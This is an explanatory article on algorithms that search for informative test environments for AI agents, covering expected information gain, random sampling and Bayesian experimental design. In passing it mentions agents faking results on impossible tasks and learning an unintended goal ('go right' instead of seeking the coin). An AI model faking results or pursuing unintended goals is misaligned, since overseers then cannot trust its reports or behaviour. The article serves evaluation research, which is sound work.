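# Search algorithms for generating informative test environments for AI agents

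## What makes a test environment informative

Search algorithms for test environments look through a large set of possible situations and pick out the ones worth putting an AI agent in. An AI agent is a system that acts over a series of steps, such as a controller that parks a car or a language model that browses websites and edits files. Developers and auditors learn what an agent can do and is inclined to do mostly by watching it act in tests, but they cannot test it in every situation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that a failure of a system acting over time is a whole sequence of events, which makes the space to search combinatorially large, and that a mature system may fail so rarely that random trials are unlikely to find failures. Researchers therefore use an algorithm to choose the situations,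 which requires them to define what makes a situation good. Software testers, statisticians and game researchers have defined this in quite different ways.

### Agents, environments and rollouts

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. In a game-playing agent, the policy is usually a neural network that turns the current screen into a button press. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines a language-model agent's policy as assigning a probability to each possible next action, given the goal and the whole history of observations and actions.

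An environment is one test situation, fully specified by its layout, the agent's starting position, the rules for how the world responds, and the task. The letter ξ stands for a single environment, and Ξ stands for the environment space, which is all the environments a given generator can produce. Game researchers call an environment a level, and some safety researchers call it a scenario.

A rollout is one run of the agent in one environment. It produces a record of behaviour, x, which may include every action and observation or only whether the agent succeeded. The return is the total reward the agent collects during the rollout. In many tests of language models, it is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two rollouts of the same agent in the same environment can end differently because the agent's policy or the environment can be random. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI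 agents* recommends several attempts at each task for this reason. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### The loop that the methods share

Nearly all the methods run the same loop. A generator proposes environments, a check discards or repairs the invalid ones, the agent runs in those that remain, a scoring rule rates the result, and the generator uses the ratings to propose new environments.

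Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, tested a parking agent in this way. Each environment is a list of 24 entries that specify the target space, the car's heading, its starting coordinates and the state of 20 parking slots. Their program, INDAGO-Nexus, starts from environments in which the agent failed during training. It splices pairs together, alters some entries, and repairs any list that no longer describes a valid car park. Simulating every candidate would take too much computation, so the program rates candidates with a surrogate model, a learned model that quickly predicts the result of a rollout. Here the surrogate is a small neural network that estimates the probability of failure from the list alone. The program produces and rates up to 50 generations of candidates before it selects one to simulate. The learned model in *DreamTest* (2026) generates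 the whole episode, including the agent's actions, instead of a single probability.

The validity check matters because failing a test that no sequence of actions can pass reveals nothing about the quality of the policy. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues make this point in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and they keep a test only if at least one policy out of a set has passed it. Anthropic similarly advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken. Its example is a task that asks for a script without naming a file path, while the grader looks for the script at one particular path. Discarding impossible tasks makes sense when testing ability, but such tasks can still be good tests of honesty, since the agent must either report that it could not finish or fake a result.

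Methods differ mostly in how they score environments. The same generator and agent will produce a different set of environments if the score changes.

### Competence and disposition

An agent's competence is what it can do when it tries, while its disposition is what it tends to do when it has several options, including which goal it pursues. Psychometricians and some AI researchers call dispositions propensities, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the EU's AI Code of Practice as one of the documents that now call for evaluators to consider them.

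A single rollout rarely shows whether an agent's behaviour reflects its capability or its inclination. An agent that fails may have been unable to do the task, or able but inclined to do something else. The scoring rule may also be at fault. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Success is also ambiguous, because the agent may have remembered the answer or pursued a different goal that happened to lead to the behaviour the tester wanted. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from successfully demonstrating it, and testers who rely on behaviour can observe only the demonstration.

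One remedy is to make the test so easy that a wrong answer should reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) wrote such questions for *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In one illustration, an agent that likes red must choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Any current model can compare 100 with 101, so a wrong choice points to the preference. The researchers prompted models from six families to lean one way or the other, and predicted the models' success better from competence and disposition together than from either alone.

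### Expected information gain

A hypothesis, h, is a claim about the agent that predicts how it will behave in each environment, such as "it cannot jump wide gaps" or "it prefers red." A tester with several hypotheses can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how much a rollout in a given environment would help to choose among them.

The prior, p(h), is the probability the tester gives each hypothesis before the test. The posterior, p(h | x, ξ), is its probability after the tester has seen record x in environment ξ. Bayes' rule supplies it: multiply each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to x, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Entropy measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities leaves:

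H(h) = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

The sum runs over the hypotheses. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain, and one bit when two are equally probable. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.)

After a rollout, the information gained is the fall in entropy from prior to posterior. Before the rollout nobody knows what x will be, so the tester averages over the possibilities:

EIG(ξ) = H(h) − E[H(h | x, ξ)]

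EIG(ξ) is the expected information gain of environment ξ. H(h) is the entropy of the prior, and H(h | x, ξ) is the entropy of the posterior after record x in that environment. E is the average over all possible records, each weighted by its probability under the prior and the hypotheses together. A single surprising record can leave the tester less certain, but the expected information gain is never negative.

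According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experimental designs in this way in 1956. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) notes that this quantity is the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome. It therefore also equals the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew which hypothesis was true. Except in toy cases, computing the average takes a lot of computation, and much of the work in Bayesian experimental design goes into estimating it.

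### A worked example

Suppose an agent has learned to play a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it now collects the coin reliably. It may have learned to seek the coin or just to go right. Its training record fits both hypotheses equally well, so each gets a prior probability of one half, and the entropy over the two is one bit. This example simplifies an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), and the numbers that follow are invented.

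The first example is a familiar level with the coin in its usual place, where both hypotheses predict success with probability 0.9. A success multiplies both priors by 0.9 and a failure multiplies both by 0.1, so after rescaling, each hypothesis still has probability one half. The expected information gain is 0 bits for any number of rollouts.

A very wide pit in front of the coin could lower the probability of success to 0.05 under both hypotheses. The gain would again be 0 bits, because the agent would be equally likely to fail whether it was after the coin or merely heading right.

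In the final environment, the pit is filled in and the coin is moved to a ledge off the main route. A coin-seeking agent should get the coin with probability 0.9, while an agent that goes right will reach it by accident with probability 0.2. The overall chance of success is the mean of the two, 0.55. After a success, the probability of "seeks the coin" is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, which leaves 0.68 bits of entropy. After a failure, the probability of "goes right" is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, which leaves 0.50 bits. The weighted average is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.60, so the expected gain is about 0.40 bits out of a possible 1. Two successes in a row would raise the probability of "seeks the coin" to about 0.95.

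A test with an uncertain outcome can also be uninformative. If both hypotheses predicted success with probability 0.5, the result would provide 0 bits of information about which one is correct.

All these figures depend on the list of hypotheses. The level with the pit would be a good test if the question were whether the agent can jump. The level with the ledge scores 0.40 bits, but it cannot separate "goes right" from "heads for the wall at the end", because the wall has not moved. Langosco and colleagues also had to consider this rival explanation. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *BoxingGym* that expected information gain measures an experiment's value only if the tester's model of the outcomes is correct. If the true explanation is missing from the list, the calculation can rate a useless environment highly. Rainforth and colleagues accept that heuristics may do better where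 nobody can build an accurate model.

### Four targets of search

The coin levels help to pull apart four things that a search might look for.

A test's difficulty is how often agents in general fail it. Betten and colleagues score a test by the share of their reference policies that fail it, provided that at least one passes. Psychometricians have long distinguished difficulty from discrimination, which is how well an item separates test-takers of different ability. In the standard model that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A larger a makes the curve steeper. But even an item with a steep curve separates two agents only if its difficulty is near their abilities, because both agents fail an item that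 is far too hard for them.

Failure is specific to the agent under test, which can fail where nearly every other agent would pass, as with the pots of money. Corso and colleagues divide the search for failure into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how probable failure is. A cost function usually guides the search. For example, it can measure the closest distance between two aircraft, so that the search moves from near misses towards collisions. In the coin game, such a search would settle on the pit, where the agent fails 95% of the time and the tester learns nothing about its goal.

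Diversity is a property of a set of environments. Researchers added it as a criterion because failure searches tend to repeat themselves, often converging on a single failure (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024). Bartlett and colleagues rewarded tests for being far from those already chosen as well as for being likely to cause failure. They found up to 83% more distinct failures in a self-driving task, and up to 40% more in parking, than an earlier method that searched only for failures. The tester still has to decide which differences matter. A thousand coin levels with new enemies and scenery are diverse by most measures, but they provide 0 bits of information about the agent's goal if the coin is always at the right-hand end.

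A test environment is discriminating when rival hypotheses predict clearly different behaviour in it. Discrimination is the target that expected information gain measures. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) gives a simple example, in which an algorithm must work out whether a robot needs a charged battery to move a vehicle. Both hypotheses predict success when the battery is charged, so the algorithm runs the robot with the battery flat.

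It is rarely obvious which environments will be informative, and intuition can mislead. *Game Design for Eliciting Distinguishable Behavior* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tests games meant to reveal whether a player is loss-averse, gain-seeking or neutral. In the most intuitive design, a path with a penalty in the middle and a prize at the end, simulated players of all three types walked the whole path. A classifier that saw only their moves named the type correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A hand-designed grid raised accuracy only to 48%. Accuracy reached 82% when an algorithm chose the grid's rewards, and the odds that a move would fail, to maximise mutual information. The simulated players made decisions in the way the algorithm assumed, which real agents may not.

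The main families of algorithms differ in which of the four targets they pursue.

| Family | What the search optimises | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural generation with random sampling | Nothing; it draws from Ξ at random | None, though the generator may supply diversity |
| Bayesian experimental design | Expected information gain | Discrimination |
| Adaptive selection from a fixed set of tasks | Information about the agent's level of ability | Discrimination between levels |
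| Monte Carlo tree search | A failure, often the most likely one, or a gap between two agents | Failure, or discrimination between agents |
| Quality-diversity search | The best example in each cell of an archive, a grid of stored environments | Diversity, together with failure or difficulty |
| Unsupervised environment design | Regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own | Difficulty that the agent could overcome |
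| Generation by language models | Whatever the prompt requests and a judge model (a language model that scores the record) rates highly | Usually failure |

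## Procedural generation and random sampling

Procedural generation means producing environments with a program instead of building each one by hand. The simplest way to choose tests is to run the program with random settings and test the agent in the resulting environments. Developers use the same random variation in training, where they call it domain randomisation.

### From parameters and a seed to an environment

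A parameterised generator is a function that produces an environment, ξ = G(c, s). The parameters c are settings that the tester chooses or samples, such as the width of a pit or the number of enemies. The seed s is a whole number that starts a pseudorandom number generator, whose output determines every detail the parameters leave open. The same parameters and seed always give the same environment, so a tester can record a test as a few numbers and rebuild it exactly.

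*ComplexMCP* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that use software tools. Its seed determines, for example, whether a particular user exists and what permissions that user has, while the structure of the environment stays the same. An agent has to look these facts up each time, because an answer that is right under one seed may be wrong under another.

The generator's code and the permitted parameter ranges both limit the environment space Ξ. If the coin game's code always puts the coin at the right-hand end, Ξ does not contain the level with the coin on a ledge, so searching every seed will not find it. Langosco and colleagues had to change the game before they could see what goal their agents were pursuing.

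### Sampling, building and checking

The simplest sampling method draws each parameter independently and uniformly from its range. With few samples, this leaves gaps in the range. If a tester divides a range into five equal intervals and draws five values, the chance that every interval receives one is only about 4%.

Latin hypercube sampling closes the gaps in each parameter separately. For n samples, it cuts every parameter's range into n equal intervals, draws one value from each, and shuffles the values before combining them with those of the other parameters. Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, give the effect on an average. Let f be the agent's score as a function of the parameters. Independent draws give the average score a variance of Var(f)/n, while Latin hypercube sampling gives approximately

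(1/n) × [Var(f) − Σ Var(f_j)]

Here f_j is the main effect of parameter j, the change in the score with that parameter once the others are averaged out. The method therefore helps most when parameters affect the score separately, as *The Last Expectation* (2026) also notes. The method also keeps the estimate unbiased.

Latin hypercube sampling helps much less when a behaviour depends on a combination of parameters. If a behaviour appears only in the top hundredth of one parameter's range, a Latin hypercube of 100 samples always includes such a case, while 100 independent draws include one 63% of the time. If the behaviour instead needs two parameters to be in their top tenths together, which is also a hundredth of the space, the Latin hypercube's chance falls to 67%, compared with 63% for independent draws. The samples can happen to line up along a diagonal and leave large areas empty, so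 Lin and Tang describe designs that also keep the samples far apart.

After sampling, the program builds each environment and checks that it is solvable. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tester that generates tasks with Latin hypercube sampling. To check solvability, a planner independent of the agent tries sequences of actions in the simulator until it finds a safe solution. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent.

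In Lava, one of the simulators, the agent must cross a grid without stepping on lava. AIProbe samples the grid's width, from 3 to 50 cells, and the number of lava tiles, from zero to enough to fill the grid. Of 10,000 tasks, about 6,800 had no safe solution, and the standard agent completed all the others. Without the planner, a tester would have recorded a failure rate of about 68% for an agent that had made no errors.

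In the game Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks. The agent failed about 8,000 of the tasks, but fewer than 300 of those failures could be attributed to the agent from the planner's results. The planner could not handle a walking robot at all, because the physics simulation did not produce exactly the same result each time it ran.

Other generators avoid the search by making environments solvable from the start. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) builds text adventures by working out which areas the player can reach, then locking 40% of the doors or containers while keeping the game solvable. It also adds keys and objects as distractors. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), a language model writes long tasks for a computer terminal in segments. It carries out each segment in the real software before writing the next,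 which leaves a solution that testers can replay.

An environment's instructions, tools and grader must also agree with one another. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for software tasks, many developers run the generated code in a sandbox or against unit tests and discard whatever crashes or hangs.

Next, the tester removes duplicates, which saves rollouts but changes what the results measure. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* keeps at most one starting environment for each kind of software system, 136 in all. An average over such a set gives a rare kind of system the same weight as a common one. The tester then runs the agent in the remaining environments.

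### Procgen and the held-out levels

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games from OpenAI, each with its own level generator. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) used it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test whether agents learn a skill or memorise their training levels. The generators vary the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. They do not guarantee that every level is solvable, but the researchers believe that more than 99% of levels are.

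Two settings let a developer train and test an agent on different levels. According to the documentation for DI-engine, a reinforcement learning toolkit, one sets the lowest seed and the other sets the number of distinct levels, with zero meaning no limit. For example, a developer can train an agent on 500 seeds and test it on levels from the rest.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did far better on their training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The researchers also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, which is roughly how the older Atari benchmark works. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about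 the game in general.

An agent can score high on its training levels either by memorising them or by learning to play. Testing it on held-out levels shows which it did, and almost any new level works for this purpose.

However, the held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels. Langosco and colleagues based their coin experiment on CoinRun, one of the 16 games. In the standard version, the coin is at the far end of every level, including the held-out ones, so an agent whose only goal is to go right passes the test.

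### How many samples random search needs

Suppose that a fraction p of environments is revealing, in the sense that a rollout there would show the behaviour the tester is looking for. The chance that n independent draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a randomly sampled environment has a small probability p of being revealing, a tester needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one revealing environment, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If p is 0.001, that is about 3,000 samples. A tester who draws 3,000 environments and finds none that is revealing can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.001.

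The number of samples needed grows quickly when several conditions must coincide. If each of five independent parameters has to fall in a particular tenth of its range, p is 0.00001 and the tester needs about 300,000.

Randomness in the agent increases the number of samples needed. If the agent shows the behaviour in only half of its rollouts in a revealing environment, the tester needs 6,000 samples instead of 3,000. Running the agent twice in each environment catches the behaviour 75% of the time, which lowers the number of environments to 4,000 but raises the number of rollouts to 8,000. When rollouts use most of the resources, a tester who only wants to find the behaviour is better off running each one in a new environment.

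### Generators written by language models

Writing a generator takes skilled work, which used to limit testers to a few kinds of environment, but language models can now write the code. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) expands a short theme into a description of the goals, rules and rewards, and then into a structured specification. Coding agents use the specification to write a game, a level generator and a validator that checks basic properties such as whether the goal is reachable. The agents run the code and repair it until it works or the budget runs out. Each "environment" in *AutoEnv* is a whole game with its own generator, and ξ corresponds to one of its levels.

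Of 100 themes, 90 produced code that ran, 87 of those reliably produced valid levels, and 65 also passed a final check on the rewards. Zhang and colleagues kept 36 of these, chosen for variety and suitable difficulty, with 358 validated levels in total. The average cost was $4.12 per theme, including those that failed, or about $6.30 per environment that passed. Seven language models, all from 2025 or earlier, earned between 12% and 49% of the estimated maximum reward.

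The final check discards an environment if a weaker model consistently earns more than a stronger one, because the researchers then treat the rewards as close to random. This catches broken scoring, but it would also discard an environment where the stronger model does worse because it is inclined to do something else, which a tester interested in dispositions would want to keep. *ReSyn* (2026), in which a language model writes generators of reasoning puzzles, avoids this drawback by keeping a generator only if puzzles with a higher difficulty setting are solved less often.

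Comparing groups of generated environments can also be misleading. Eight of the 36 AutoEnv games use deliberately counterintuitive wording, such as poison that restores health. The models scored higher on these games (41% on average) than on the 28 with ordinary wording (35%). But when the researchers reversed the wording of ordinary games without changing the rules, scores fell by 69%. The models probably did better on the original eight because those games happened to have easier rules.

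*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for agents such as OpenClaw, which use email, calendars and other services. A tester might ask in plain words for ten email tasks of medium difficulty. A language model breaks the request into actions, objects and constraints in one call, and writes the task, tools, starting data and scoring rules in another.

Each task then has to pass three checks:

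- **Format:** ordinary code runs 12 tests, for example that the scoring weights add up to about one and that no safety rule forbids an action the scoring requires.
- **Coverage:** every action, object and constraint in the request must appear in the task.
- **Feasibility:** a single call to a language model looks for anything that would make the task impossible.

If a task fails, the program regenerates it up to three times before giving up. It produced 1,040 environments in 18 hours for $80, or about eight cents each, whereas a person needs roughly two hours to write one. At that price, 3,000 environments would cost about $230, not including the cost of running agents in them.

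Eight models averaged between 44% and 59% on the full set. Faulty tasks may account for some of the shortfall, since a language model's judgment that a task is feasible is weaker evidence than a planner's solution. The services are simulated and respond predictably, and Li and colleagues warn that an agent that does well on them may fail on real ones.

### Editing an environment step by step

Two random environments usually differ in many ways, so when an agent passes one and fails the other, the tester cannot tell which difference mattered. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead create each environment by making a known edit to the previous one. Their program, ProEvolve, represents an online shop as a graph. The nodes are items of data, such as an order number, and the edges include the tools that lead from one item to another. A language model plans a change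 to the graph, and the program updates the code and data to match.

The first edit adds a capability, such as paying in instalments, the second adds shortcuts that replace several steps with one, and the third removes tools. The program made 50 chains of four versions each from one shop with 51 tools, along with 3,000 tasks. Together, the 200 versions contain 384 different tools, so the edits also enlarge Ξ. About 96% of the versions had no faults in the tools' code.

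GPT-5 completed 56% of task stages in the original shop, 65% after the addition, 77% with the shortcuts and 45% after the removals. After the removals, its tool calls rose from about 15 to 21 per task because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of the edits, because ProEvolve samples new tasks for every version.

### Averages over a known distribution

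A tester who samples at random knows how likely each environment was to enter the test. The plain average of the agent's scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of its average over the whole distribution. With independent draws, the margin of error does not depend on how many parameters the generator has. If an agent succeeds in half of 1,000 sampled environments, its estimated success rate over the distribution is 50%, give or take about three points.

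Directed search chooses environments based on earlier results or a model's guess, so the share of failures among them is a poor guide to how common failure is, unless the tester can correct for the selection. Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-4o to propose tasks that an agent would probably fail. In an aircraft collision simulator, its proposals caused many more failures than Latin hypercube samples, but covered only about an eightieth as much of the state space.

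The average applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Lava had so many impossible tasks partly because AIProbe was as likely to fill a grid with lava as to leave it nearly empty. When a language model generates the environments, nobody can write down the distribution. ClawEnvKit gives its model the names of the last ten tasks to discourage repeats, so its environments are not independent draws.

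Small samples can also be less stable than they look. Li and colleagues built a second set of 104 tasks and report that scores on it stay within 2% of those on the full 1,040. But in their results, the two sets rank MiniMax M2.5 and M2.7 in opposite orders. M2.5 scored 43.6 on the large set and 51.4 on the small one, while M2.7 scored 49.4 and 44.9.

Random sampling is best suited to one of the three tasks that Corso and colleagues distinguish, estimating the probability of failure, as long as failures are not too rare. It can also find a behaviour that appears in one environment in a hundred, which takes about 300 samples. Far more samples are practical in Procgen, because its games run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. For a language-model agent that needs an hour per rollout, 3,000 samples would take 125 days of computer time.

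## Bayesian experimental design

In Bayesian experimental design, the environment is the experiment, and the tester chooses its layout, rewards and rules. The tester first simulates how the agent would behave in each candidate environment under each hypothesis about it, then runs the real agent only in the environments with the highest expected information gain (EIG). This avoids the many uninformative runs that come from sampling environments at random.

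Lindley intended expected information gain (EIG) for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world." Statisticians now use it widely to choose experiments, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer noted in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2010). Psychologists have mostly used it to choose conditions within a fixed task, such as which question to ask next.

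Rafferty, Zaharia and Griffiths (2014) applied Bayesian experimental design to whole games in *Optimally Designing Games for Behavioural Research*, which followed a conference paper, *Optimally Designing Games for Cognitive Science Research* (2012). They start from a model of how people learn and choose actions, simulate players, and search for the game that should reveal most about the model's parameters. A summary, *Optimal game design for behavioral research and educational assessment*, reports that the method correctly predicted which of several concept-learning games would give better estimates. The best games needed half as many players to reach the same precision.

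### From hypotheses to an environment

Besides a generator of environments, the method needs a set of hypotheses, a prior probability for each, and a simulator of how an agent would behave if a given hypothesis were true. The simulator is usually the hardest to supply. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, stress that every theory has to be expressed as a computational model. To test whether an agent is cautious, for example, the tester has to specify how likely a cautious agent is to take each action in each situation.

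A common simulator combines a planner with some randomness. For hypothesis h, the planner works out Q_h(s, a), the value that such an agent would place on action a in state s. The probability of choosing the action is then

p(a | s, h) = exp(η Q_h(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q_h(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. A large η makes the agent pick the best action almost every time, while η = 0 makes it choose at random.

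The tester then works through these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis h from the prior and simulate a rollout of that kind of agent in a candidate environment ξ.
2. Calculate how probable the resulting record x is under every hypothesis, by multiplying together the probabilities of the actions in it.
3. Use Bayes' rule to find the posterior, and note how much the log probability of the hypothesis drawn in step 1 has risen: log p(h | x, ξ) − log p(h).
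4. Repeat many times and average the results to estimate EIG(ξ).
5. Do the same for the other candidate environments and choose the one with the highest estimate.
6. Run the real agent there and calculate the posterior from its actual record.

Because step 2 uses every action, one rollout can be far more informative than a pass/fail result. If one hypothesis gives each of ten observed actions a probability of 0.8 and another gives each of them 0.5, the likelihood ratio is about 110 to 1 in favour of the first.

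Step 5 can also be automated. With *webppl-oed*, a program by Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, a researcher specifies the competing models and the space of experiments, and the program searches that space for high EIG. But the space grows quickly when the experiment is a whole environment. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* points out that the designer may have to set a reward and transition probabilities for every action in every state.

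### Estimating the expected information gain

When there are only a few hypotheses, a computer can carry out step 3 exactly. It usually cannot when h is a continuous quantity, such as a degree of loss aversion, because Bayes' rule then requires averaging the probability of the record over infinitely many values of h. Researchers have three main ways around this problem.

Nested Monte Carlo estimates the average by sampling. It starts from an equivalent form of the definition, EIG(ξ) = E[log p(x | h, ξ) − log p(x | ξ)], where p(x | ξ) is the probability of the record averaged over the prior. The program simulates N pairs of hypothesis and record. For each pair it draws M further hypotheses from the prior to estimate that average:

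EIG(ξ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [log p(xᵢ | hᵢ, ξ) − log((1/M) Σⱼ p(xᵢ | hᵢⱼ, ξ))]

With N and M both at 1,000, scoring one environment takes about a million probability calculations. The estimate also tends to be too high, because the formula subtracts the logarithm of an average over a small sample, which is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) use an estimator of this type and note that its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/M, so both numbers have to be large for the error to be small.

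These errors matter more when an algorithm searches over the estimates, because it tends to pick designs whose scores are high by chance. In a regression problem with ten design settings, Abdulsamad and colleagues found that ordinary optimisation chose designs about 10% less informative than the best one. They reduced the shortfall to about 2.5% by spreading their choice over a range of designs and penalising concentration on a few too quickly.

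If the record has only a few possible values, the inner sampling is unnecessary. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler estimator for yes-or-no outcomes, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. For the coin on the ledge, where the two hypotheses predicted success with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.99 − 0.60, or about 0.40 bits, as before. A record of 50 actions has far too many possible values for this approach.

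The variational method replaces the true posterior with an approximation, q(h | x), which usually comes from a neural network that reads the record. Since EIG is the fall in entropy from prior to posterior,

EIG(ξ) = E[log p(h | x, ξ)] + H(h)

Adding and subtracting log q(h | x) gives

EIG(ξ) = E[log q(h | x)] + E[log(p(h | x, ξ) / q(h | x))] + H(h)

The middle term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the approximation from the true posterior. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative, so removing the term leaves a lower bound:

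EIG(ξ) ≥ E[log q(h | x)] + H(h)

The two sides are equal when q is the true posterior. The tester needs only simulated pairs of hypothesis and record to calculate the bound, not the probability of a record. Training the network to identify the hypothesis raises the bound, as does changing the environment to make the hypotheses easier to tell apart. A program can therefore improve the network and the environment together.

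A low bound may mean that the environment is uninformative or that the network is poor. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses and the network always gives the true one a probability of 0.8. The bound is then 1 + log₂ 0.8, or about 0.68 bits. But the true EIG is the full 1 bit, because the hypothesis with the higher probability is always the true one.

An ordinary variational network has to be trained again whenever the environment changes. In amortised design, the tester trains a network q(h | x, ξ) that also receives a description of the environment, using simulated rollouts from many environments. The tester can then reuse the network to score each candidate:

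EIG(ξ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [log q(hᵢ | xᵢ, ξ) − log p(hᵢ)]

Each candidate still needs simulated rollouts, but the network replaces the posterior calculation. Training the network takes a lot of computation up front, so the method is worthwhile only when the tester has many environments or records to score.

### Choosing one environment or planning a sequence

A tester who can run several rollouts can repeat the procedure, using the posterior from each rollout as the prior for the next. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) applies this to 20 Questions, with a language model as the experimenter and its questions as the experiments. In the paper's example, the mystery person is already known to have been born in the 20th century, so "Born in the 19th century?" has an EIG of about zero, while "European?" has an EIG of 0.80 bits.

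Their program raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions. The program chose questions by EIG, but language models often proposed people who did not fit the earlier answers, so it also removed these people before calculating the EIG.

Choosing the best single test at each step can miss tests that are informative only in combination. Suppose a tester does not know whether an agent prefers coins or gems, or whether it reads a red door as meaning coins or gems. Letting the agent choose between a red door and a blue one gives 0 bits about its preference, because a coin-lover and a gem-lover are equally likely to pick red. Asking it to open the coin door also gives 0 bits, because that shows only how it reads the colours. Together, the two tests reveal the preference completely. A tester who looks only one step ahead and scores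 only information about the preference would have no reason to run either test.

Planning the whole sequence avoids this but is rarely practical. With 100 candidate environments, there are 10 billion possible sequences of five, and even more possible plans if later choices can depend on earlier results.

An alternative that takes less computation is to train a policy that picks the next experiment directly from the history. Hartmann and colleagues trained language models to do this in 20 Questions, rewarding them for the EIG of the next question and for guessing the answer within three questions. Training more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters, and each game required less than a twenty-fifth of the computation that BED-LLM uses. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the success rate rose by only 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants. BED-LLM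 still did better in two of the four comparisons. The reward for information also counts only the next question, so the trained policy does not fully solve the problem of the two doors.

### Games that reveal attitudes to loss

Yang and colleagues used the variational bound to design the games that raised a classifier's accuracy from 44–48% to 82%. Each simulated player treats a gain of r as a gain of r^g and a loss of r as a loss of r^l. The exponents g and l are both 1 for a neutral player, 1.2 and 0.7 for a typical gain-seeker, and 0.7 and 1.2 for a typical loss-averse player. The gain-seeker therefore treats a prize of 5 as 6.9 and a penalty of 3 as 2.2, while the loss-averse player treats them as 3.1 and 3.7. The players plan their moves using these distorted values, with some randomness.

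The hand-designed games used the same prize and penalty. Loss-averse players still went for the prize, probably because a player who stays on the last square collects it repeatedly, and the total eventually outweighs a single penalty.

The program could change the reward on every square and the chance that a move right would fail. A recurrent neural network read the moves one at a time and estimated g and l. The researchers replaced the random choice of action with a smooth approximation, so the program could calculate how a small change to any reward would affect the bound. The program then adjusted the game and the network by gradient descent. The prior covered all values of g and l from 0.5 to 1.5.

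Optimising the rewards alone raised the classifier's accuracy to 68% on a path of six squares and 66% on a grid of three rows by six. The optimised path resembled the hand-designed one but had small rewards near the start, which kept loss-averse players there, though neutral players behaved much the same way. Optimising the chance of failed moves as well barely helped on the path (69%) but raised accuracy on the grid to 82%. On the resulting grid, loss-averse players moved up at the start and stayed there, neutral players went along the bottom row, and gain-seekers explored the middle row, which mixed high and low rewards.

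Yang and colleagues then made the players more erratic than the design process had assumed. At the highest noise level, a player who would have chosen one of two actions 90% of the time chose it only 71% of the time.

| Game | Accuracy, players as assumed | Accuracy, some added noise | Accuracy, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed path | 44% | 51% | 48% |
| Path with optimised rewards | 68% | 68% | 65% |
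| Grid with optimised rewards and transitions | 82% | 78% | 73% |

The optimised games kept most of their advantage, but this was a fairly easy test because the noisy players still planned the way the researchers had assumed, and the classifier learned from examples of their noisy play.

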